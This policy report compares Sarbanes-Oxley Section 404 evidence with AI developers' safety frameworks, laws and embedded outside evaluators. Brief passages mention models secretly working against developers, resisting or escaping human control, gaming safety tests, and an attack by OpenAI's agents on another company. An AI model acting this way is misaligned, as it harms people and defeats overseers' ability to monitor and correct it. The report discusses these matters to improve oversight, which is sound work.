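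Cunningham and Coates disagree about how much choice this law leaves companies. Coates says that a company may reject its auditor's advice on controls if it tells investors about the weakness. Cunningham replies that the auditor must still do the work and that few managers will defy it, so the system is "quasi-mandatory". One study of 733 companies that reported a weakness in the three years to 2006 found that 59 percent had fixed it within a year, and 30 percent still had it after three. Most companies evidently felt pressure to comply, but a large minority tolerated having to disclose the weakness.

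### What share prices show

If investors expect a rule to cost a company more than it brings in, the share price should fall when the rule becomes more likely. In *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2007), Zhang found that US companies' share prices did significantly worse on key dates in the Act's passage than those of foreign companies not traded in the United States. Cunningham cites losses of 13 to 15 percent around the Act's passage, which would make it one of the most expensive laws ever for stock market investors.

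That figure is hard to believe. Christian Leuz, an accounting professor, found that other bad news, including news about war with Iraq, came out on Zhang's dates. Other researchers chose different dates and found that prices rose. Each team had to decide which days in a long political process had made the Act more likely to pass, and its results depended on that choice.

Zhang's test of the SEC's postponements is better evidence, because the dates were clear and both groups of companies were exposed to the same news. Larger companies showed no clear gain from a longer delay, but the 1.3 percent gain described earlier comes to about $290,000 at the median small company. Investors seem to have thought Section 404 would cost such a company more than it was worth to them.

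Brown, Elayan and colleagues (2016), in *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers from compliance*, found the opposite for a later date. Small companies' shares fell on November 4, 2009, when it was announced that their exemption from the auditor's check would become permanent. Most of the loss was at companies that had not volunteered for the check.

Both results could be right. During the early postponements, investors were pricing in an expensive audit under untested rules. By 2009 the PCAOB had relaxed the standard, small companies were already filing management's report, and the news concerned only the auditor's check. But the later study uses only one day's prices, which is weak evidence that investors had changed their minds.

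### Cheaper capital after a clean opinion

A company's cost of equity is the yearly return that investors demand for holding its shares. If they trust the accounts less, they demand more, and the company gets less money for each new share it sells. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and three colleagues (2009) followed companies' cost of equity as news about their controls came out. *SOX after Ten Years* gives three of their results, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

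| Event | Change in cost of equity |
|---|---|
| Company first discloses a control problem | Up 93 |
| Auditor confirms that the company has fixed it | Down 151 |
| Company that looked likely to have a problem gets a clean opinion | Down 116 |

These effects are large. For a company with shares worth $500 million, 151 basis points is about $7.5 million a year in lower expected returns. By comparison, companies with a float of $75 million to $700 million spent about $1 million a year on all of Section 404, according to the SEC's survey of executives.

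This comparison may overstate the rule's benefit, though, because companies that repair their controls often replace managers and directors too, and investors may be responding to the better management. The third result avoids this problem because these companies had reported nothing to repair. Investors had reason to suspect them, and their capital became cheaper after the auditor cleared them. A company that investors already trusted would gain less.

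Cunningham says there is little evidence in general that bad reports on controls lower share prices or raise the cost of capital. Besides the 93 basis points, the ten-year review cites a drop of about 1 percent in share prices when companies disclosed a material weakness, and a separate study that found higher borrowing costs. These effects are modest, but they suggest that investors read the reports and act on them.

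Coates also notes that bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share, widened during the scandals and narrowed after the Act. The narrowing could reflect restored trust, but markets were recovering anyway, and the comparison includes no companies that were not subject to the Act.

### Companies that left

A company goes private when a buyer acquires all its publicly held shares. It goes dark when it deregisters its shares and stops reporting to the SEC, but its outside shareholders keep their stock. Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang (2008) counted 370 companies that went dark from 2002 to 2004, compared with 114 from 1998 to 2001. They also examined several dates on which the SEC introduced or postponed Section 404 for small companies, which makes it less likely that some other event caused the rise.

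This is good evidence that the cost drove some small companies out of public reporting. Those that left were performing worse than those that stayed, were closer to financial distress, and had weaker accounting and boards. Defenders of the Act can say that it removed companies more prone to fraud, but the outside shareholders of a company that goes dark still own part of it and now know less about it. A rule meant to protect them left them worse off, at least in the short run.

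The evidence on companies going private is weaker. Ellen Engel, Rachel Hayes and Xue Wang found that going-private deals jumped in the 33 months after the Act, mostly among very small companies. The median one was worth $23 million. Another team compared US companies with foreign ones and found an increase only among those worth less than $30 million. Such companies never had to get an auditor's attestation, but they couldn't know that at the time, because the SEC had only postponed the requirement. Leuz found a similar trend in Britain, which suggests that cheap loans and private equity explain part of the increase.

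Cunningham's more recent examples include Walgreens and Nordstrom, which agreed to go private in 2025. Section 404 is unlikely to have motivated companies of this size. He puts the average yearly budget for complying with the Act at $1.6 million, and the Walgreens deal was worth nearly $10 billion.

### Companies that never listed

The bunching study discussed earlier offers the most careful estimate of how much regulation discourages companies from listing. A 2022 version, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022), uses companies' efforts to stay small to estimate the cost of the rules in dollars. A company just above a threshold can get below it by borrowing instead of selling shares, but too much debt is costly. A company far above the threshold won't bother. For a company somewhere in between, the extra debt would cost the same as following the rules, so the cost of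 that debt equals what the company expects the rules to cost. The researchers identified that company by comparing the distribution of company sizes with the distribution in years when the threshold did not exist.

They estimated that all the rules they studied, not just Section 404, cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value. Columbia Business School gives the later version's estimate as 4.3 percent. That figure is the present value of all future costs, though Cunningham's statement to Congress that the median company "spends" 4.3 percent of its market value on compliance makes it sound like a yearly cost. The yearly cost in the 2022 version was about 2.1 percent of operating earnings before depreciation.

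The researchers then studied how these costs affected 21,066 venture-backed private companies, a group that supplies about half of all initial public offerings (IPOs).

| Case | Yearly chance that a company goes public |
|---|---|
| Actual average since 2000 | 0.95% |
| Without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 0.96% |
| Without any of the estimated costs | 1.4% |
| Before 2000 (implied by the paper's figures) | about 7% |

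Removing every cost in the estimate would reverse only 7.4 percent of the decline in IPOs. Removing Sarbanes-Oxley alone would reverse almost none of it, because most IPO candidates are small enough to avoid its expensive parts. The method misses rules that apply to companies of every size, such as the officers' certifications, so the true effect is probably somewhat larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the decline.

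The timing also weakens the case that the Act caused the fall in the number of public companies. Columbia puts that number at more than 8,000 in the 1990s. If it was about 6,500 when the Act passed, as Cunningham says, much of the fall came before the Act. Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu found that IPOs by small companies dropped in 2001, a year before the Act, and did not recover after Congress permanently exempted such companies. They think small companies have become less profitable as independent businesses and that larger firms can now bring products to market faster.

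Some evidence supports the critics. One study found that after the Act, private companies in the United States became more likely to sell themselves to another company than to go public, while British ones did not. Another found that IPOs partly recovered after the JOBS Act of 2012. At the 2025 hearing, Abigail Allen, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, cited an estimate by Ewens and his coauthors that the JOBS Act brings about 28 more companies to market each year. That would be about 360 companies by 2025, a real gain but small next to the decline of several thousand in the number of public companies. The American Securities Association, a trade group, said in a 2025 statement that perhaps no other law has done more to discourage IPOs, which goes well beyond what these studies show.

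Coates goes too far the other way when he says that the record number of IPOs in 2021 disproves any harm. Many of that year's newcomers were shell companies, and nearly all newly listed companies could put off attestation for up to five years, so the boom is weak evidence of how the rule affects the companies it covers. He also cites a 2003 survey of 336 finance chiefs who did not rank Section 404 as a significant concern when thinking about going public, but no company had yet paid for a controls audit.

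The SEC's 2026 proposal relies partly on a link between lower compliance costs and more listings. Georgiev fairly calls the evidence for this link "mixed at best".

### Research at young companies

The Act may also have made companies more cautious. *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors* (Allen, 2025) describes a study of young companies that were still losing cash and raising money to grow. They were not necessarily small, with an average market value of $564 million. The researchers compared them with mature companies that came under attestation and with young companies that were exempt. After attestation began, the young companies spent less on research and filed fewer patents, and the patents they did file were less risky and led to less follow-up work. The researchers found no improvement in these companies' accounts, while mature companies' accounts did improve.

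Allen's explanation is that attestation takes money from research and pushes decisions up to head office, even though exploratory work depends on people being free to try things and fail. The claim about money is easier to accept, because few financial controls decide which experiment a laboratory runs next, although rules about who may approve spending can slow the work down.

Other studies disagree about investment more generally. Two teams found that US companies cut investment after 2002 compared with British or Canadian ones. Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, compared companies just above and just below $75 million. In an earlier version, cited in the ten-year review, investment fell about equally in both groups, and the decline had begun by 1999. That weakens the claim that the law reduced investment generally,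 but it doesn't contradict Allen, who studied younger and mostly larger companies.

In Allen's figures, about a fifth of public companies from 2020 to 2024 were young by her definition, and two thirds of those were already exempt because of their size or revenue. So the companies with the clearest case for relief make up at most about 7 percent of the total. A higher size threshold would exempt some of them, but also many mature companies that seem to benefit from the check.

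### Who pays and who gains

Shareholders pay for the controls and the audit out of their company's profits, and auditors collect the fees. When investors trust the accounts more, the company can raise capital more cheaply, but some of the benefit goes to people who own no shares in it.

Fraud at one company hurts others. Coates cites research showing that when a company's false accounts come to light, the share prices of honest rivals fall too. In a study by Mariassunta Giannetti and Tracy Yue Wang, households in a state where a fraud had been revealed sold shares in honest companies, and capital became more expensive for the honest companies based there.

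A manager deciding whether to pay for an attestation has no reason to count these effects. As an invented example, suppose the attestation would cost $1 million a year, save the company's own shareholders $800,000, and save investors in other companies $500,000. The manager would turn it down, although everyone together would be $300,000 better off with it. If it saved other investors only $100,000, turning it down would be the right choice overall. This argument therefore can't justify a mandate without an estimate of the savings to others. That estimate depends on how much fraud and error attestations prevent, and nobody knows how much fraud they prevent.

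Most of the studies above would miss such a gain. Bunching shows only what a company thinks the rules cost it. Comparing companies with longer and shorter delays leaves out any benefit that both groups share.

The spillover can also be harmful. *Unexpected Consequences*, a study of the rules the SEC introduced in 2003 and 2004, found that short-staffed auditors gave priority to the clients those rules covered. Small companies not yet subject to the rules got worse service if their auditor had many larger clients.

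This helps to explain why large asset managers defend the rule while many executives oppose it. A fund that owns nearly every listed company receives most of the benefit that one company's audit brings to the others. Cunningham observes that index funds rely on such safeguards because they don't study companies one by one, while investors who read the accounts closely often find them redundant. He thinks it unfair that active investors and employees share the cost. But active investors also trade at prices that depend partly on everyone's trust in the accounts.

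### What the first ten years of research could settle

Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies for *SOX after Ten Years*. By then it was clear who bore the direct costs, and that investors learned something useful from reports of weak controls. Foreign companies became less likely to list in New York, but those that did were larger, and their total market value more than offset the loss of the small ones that stayed away.

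The review could not determine whether the Act as a whole did more good than harm. The Act reached all large US companies at about the same time, so researchers had no similar companies outside it for comparison. The best comparisons covered only companies close to the $75 million threshold. Estimates of the benefits were also much less precise than estimates of the costs. One estimate of what the scandals of 2002 cost the economy in their first year ranged from $19 billion to $57 billion, depending largely on how much of that year's fall in share prices was attributed to the scandals.

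Coates and Srinivasan concluded that the research had barely changed scholars' initial opinions, which ranged from large net benefits to large net costs. They suggested that regulators test new rules on companies chosen at random. The SEC did this in 2005, when it suspended some of its limits on short selling for about 1,000 stocks, choosing every third one on a list ranked by trading volume. It phased in Section 404 by company size instead.

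## What do AI companies' safety frameworks require, and who checks them?

Anthropic published the first well-known AI safety framework in September 2023. It was a voluntary policy covering dangerous abilities, tests and safeguards. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have a framework, but let the companies decide most of what goes in it. Outside evaluators have started to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements the companies negotiated.

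### How a framework works

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the building of better models. In biology, a model reaches High if it could really help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one. OpenAI wrote the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

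OpenAI staff first run automated tests, and specialists can follow up with slower experiments. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it has to say so publicly. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

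Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches those levels. For some levels, the framework requires a pre-release safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers models that might resist human control.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is often a matter of judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds used to be the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it wanted. The company now asks whether AI has doubled the rate of progress in AI compared with 2018 to 2024. In April it clarified that it meant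 progress in what models can do, not the productivity of its researchers.

A company's own estimates can differ widely from an outside evaluator's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the best internal model's effect on their own work at about 12 times. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

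Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

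Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then revised the policy and, among other changes, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

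### What Anthropic took out in February 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required a matching set of safeguards for each level of model ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

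The new version replaces the promise with a distinction between what Anthropic will do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits the company to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models, with outside review of some of them. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This did not restore the promise, since any company can pause without a policy.

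Later changes strengthened some parts of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, ask for outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to match the danger that most concerns the company. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the new wording narrower. He expects any leading developer to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, is the fifth in under five months.

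### What is law in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Publication | Incident reports | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required, but developers must disclose their use of it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Safety framework | To the state within 72 hours | Not required; a new state office will oversee developers |
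| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Framework and model reports go to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with exceptions |
| US testing framework | Voluntary | None known | None known | Government may examine models before release |

California's main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. A company can change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. So although the Act was already in force when Anthropic dropped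 its promise to pause, it did not prevent the change.

California lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would harm security if published, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose models could cause large-scale harm. Its code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, gives them a recognized way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five to report a serious security breach and ten to report a death. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine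 developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but an October analysis on Lawfare, a legal news site, called the result a licensing system in practice. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned in July. In early November the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, so the "none known" entries in the table may be incomplete.

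### Evaluators inside the companies

The leading companies also signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders would see the evidence and report their conclusions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work as evaluators for Anthropic.

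EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to cut material in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

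These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no cuts.

METR's larger study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog report, says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it, held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.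 METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In August, METR said it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Under Section 404, by contrast, the company being audited pays the auditor's fee.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's announcement, which gives each a separate task:

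- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and plans a second test of the systems that monitor its models.
- **Transluce** will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.
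- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask Transluce to cut non-public information from its report. Transluce controls the rest of the report and can say if a cut affected its conclusions. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. A board committee will get the full findings.

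Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and publish two reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits in public essential to the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a lot, since employees often know about problems that nobody has written down.

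Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its own pilot also falls short of that. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Critics of Anthropic's arrangement worry more about independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants in that position would probably have to step aside. The disclosure counts in METR's favor, but no outside body rules on whether the ties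 matter.

Even a perfectly independent checker would have a much harder job than an auditor checking whether two people signed off on a payment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies do report test scores, but training may have taught the models to game the tests.

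Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. That would address part of Cotra's objection, but the claims would still need agreed tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous checks, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising concerns.

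### Proposals for compulsory checks

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they regulate.

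In October, Politico published a milder bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under it, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that part because the wording was imprecise. Neither proposal was law in early December. Anthropic has set a December 15 target for a further proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

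### Section 404 and its nearest counterparts

| Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Management's yearly report on controls, 404(a) | Anthropic's Risk Reports; California's published frameworks and model reports | No required yes-or-no verdict on whether the safeguards work |
| Auditor attestation, 404(b) | METR at Anthropic; four assessors at OpenAI; outside evaluation under the EU code | No US law requires it, and the company agrees the scope |
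| COSO framework | Each company's own safety framework | No common standard that the company did not write |
| Material weakness | Crossing a threshold without the safeguards; a reportable incident | **Gap:** no shared definition of a serious weakness in safeguards |
| Restatement | Revised risk reports | No common rule on when to correct a safety claim |
| Officers' personal certifications | California's ban on misleading safety statements | No executive signs personally |
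| Audit committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | They do not hire every evaluator |
| PCAOB | Evaluators' own policies; a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum | **Gap:** no body inspects the checkers |
| SEC | California's attorney general; the EU's AI Office | No US federal regulator with a similar role |

AI developers have no shared test like the one for a material weakness. If two of them found the same flaw in their filters, one might call it a failure of its framework while the other treated it as routine maintenance. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers things that have already gone wrong, such as someone stealing a model and causing injury or death, but not flaws that haven't caused trouble yet.

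The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions, helps readers judge how free an evaluator was. The PCAOB inspects auditors' files after an audit, but the standard doesn't provide for anyone to inspect an evaluator's files.

### What a listed AI company's controls reports cover

Like any other company, an AI developer that sells shares to the public must file Section 404 reports, normally starting with its second annual report. If it is too large to count as an emerging growth company, it also needs an auditor's attestation from then on, unless the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal.

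These reports cover how the company accounts for its sales, its computing contracts and the shares it gives to staff, but not its models. Suppose a thief copies the company's most powerful model. Under US accounting rules, companies mostly record research spending as a cost when they incur it, so the model barely appears among the company's assets and the theft may not change the accounts. As with the warehouse fence, protection against theft counts under Section 404 only as far as the accounts depend on it. If the stolen model later led to lawsuits, the auditor would check how the company estimated what it might owe, but not whether it had protected the model properly.

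## Which lessons from Section 404 carry over to AI safety frameworks?

Illinois has already borrowed the main idea of Section 404(b). A law that its governor signed on July 6, 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer obeys the law and assess its internal controls for doing so (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No other state requires this. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits.

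The history of Section 404 suggests several rules for such audits, though each rule depends on conditions that may not hold for AI companies.

### Settle the scope before the first audit

Auditors tested too much in 2004, partly because they feared lawsuits and inspectors, and partly because the PCAOB published its standard midway through the first year. AI auditors will have similar fears. If a developer they had approved caused a disaster, their firms could collapse, as Arthur Andersen did. Lawmakers should therefore decide beforehand which harms and safeguards an audit covers and how much evidence is enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice.

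The accord reverses this order by requiring companies to hire their auditors by December 31, a month before their minimum internal standards for safety controls are due on January 31. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which are well developed for financial audits but barely exist for AI safety.

Fear leads auditors to test too much only if the client can't easily find a more lenient auditor. AI developers often can, because they choose their evaluators and agree on the scope with them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer could get a favorable report on a narrow scope, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary published by Federal News Network, adds that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms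 that would benefit from stricter rules, but they have a point. Evaluations need a minimum scope as well as a maximum, and someone must update the scope as new dangers appear.

For AI developers, too much testing would also waste the time of skilled people, who are harder to find than money. The average bill in the 2005 survey, $4.36 million, is less than 1 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. AS5 saved auditors' time by letting them use tests done by a company's own staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how developers could set up an internal team for such testing.

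### Collect cost figures from the first year

The SEC's 2003 cost forecast left out the auditor's fee, and the agency did not survey companies about their costs until 2008. An AI law could make developers report each audit's fees, the staff time it took and any releases it delayed, along with the weaknesses it found and how long the repairs took. It could also set a date for a public review. Levi and colleagues mention no such duties in the Illinois law, but they suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. Trial audits would supply early cost figures, which the SEC never had.

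Companies would also have to keep safety records as they make decisions. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would begin too late without such records and independent checks.

A scheduled review can do harm if it counts only costs. An audit's cost is recorded on an invoice, but a disaster it prevented leaves no record, so after a few quiet years the review would nearly always favor loosening the rules. It should also count near misses, which Brundage and colleagues, drawing on aviation, call early warnings of failure.

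### Inspect the auditors

After 2012 the PCAOB got auditors to test controls more thoroughly without rewriting AS5, by inspecting their files and publishing the results. The same approach could suit AI safety, where any written standard will leave a lot to judgment for years. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

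Several states have taken smaller steps. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one new California law allows only auditors on a state register to carry out AI audits, and another requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that California now has registered inspectors but asks "what are they inspecting against?"

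Inspectors need a standard and several audit firms to compare, such as the eight in the PCAOB's 2012 review. If only one or two organizations can evaluate a leading developer, withdrawing accreditation from one might leave nobody to do the work. Inspectors also need the full evidence, but the audit report that Illinois developers must send to the state is a redacted copy. Inspectors can also loosen a regime without much notice by checking less closely, just as they can tighten it by being strict.

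### Make it safe to admit a weakness

Companies that had disclosed a material weakness before a restatement were more likely to end up in court and to lose their executives than companies that had kept quiet. An AI rule should instead give lighter treatment to a developer that reports a weakness itself and repairs it by a set date than to one that knew and said nothing. Thomas similarly suggests sending disputed findings through a process aimed at repair and holding formal hearings only for rare conflicts that nobody can settle.

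The Illinois law may discourage candor. The auditor must explain every deviation from the act, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a frank report could be used as evidence against the developer that paid for it. Developers must also comply with their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones that are hard to violate.

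Leniency stops working if a company can admit the same weakness year after year, as many small companies do under Section 404. It also does little unless somebody could discover a hidden weakness, so protecting employees who speak up matters. Publishing a security weakness may help an attacker, so a developer should report it to the regulator immediately and to the public after repairing it.

### Choose a size threshold that catches the dangerous companies

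Some companies invested less or sold fewer shares to keep their public float below the Section 404 thresholds. Illinois uses California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests basing the trigger on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. Thomas would start with the 10^26 threshold but let the supervising agency replace it with a test of what models can do. The agency could also name individual companies as covered if they had plainly arranged their affairs to escape the rules.

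Deliberate avoidance is probably a smaller problem in AI, since few developers would give up growth beyond $500 million in revenue to save a few million on audits. The bigger risk is that a company with a dangerous model falls below the threshold without trying to. Low revenue may be a fair sign of simple accounts, but it is a much weaker guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing could have a very capable one. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this problem by covering any developer whose systems are within a year of the best, but that requires agreement on how to measure capability.

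### Decide in advance what would reverse a relaxation

Relief from Section 404 built up over two decades, from the first postponements to the SEC's 2026 proposal. Some of it was reasonable, but so far neither Congress nor the SEC has taken back an exemption from the auditor's check. Whenever an AI regulator relaxes a rule, it could state what evidence would reverse the change and let the change expire unless renewed.

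This lesson comes from years without another Enron, and AI has not had a similarly calm period. The Transparency Coalition says this year's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, alerted the public to the need for safeguards. Competition has often been the reason AI companies loosened their own rules, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An expiry date does not remove that competitive pressure, but a rule that binds every developer might.

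### An example: protecting a model from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Illinois law requires each developer's framework to cover the protection of unreleased weights, and Brundage and colleagues list theft among the risks that auditors should examine. The table applies AS5's risk-based sequence to weight protection at a hypothetical developer.

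| Step | In an audit of accounts | For theft of weights | Is the input available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what is material | An error of $5 million at the tool importer | Loss of a model that could help to cause mass harm | No agreed measure |
| Find where it could happen | Large or risky accounts and sites | Every place that holds a copy | Yes, if the company's list is complete |
| Choose controls | Matching sales to shipments, comparing spending with budgets | Limits on access, a second person's approval, alarms | Yes |
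| Test them | Inspect records, repeat the control | The same, plus hired specialists who look for gaps | Partly |
| Grade any weakness | Reasonable possibility of a material misstatement | Reasonable possibility of a theft that matters | No, because it depends on the first step |

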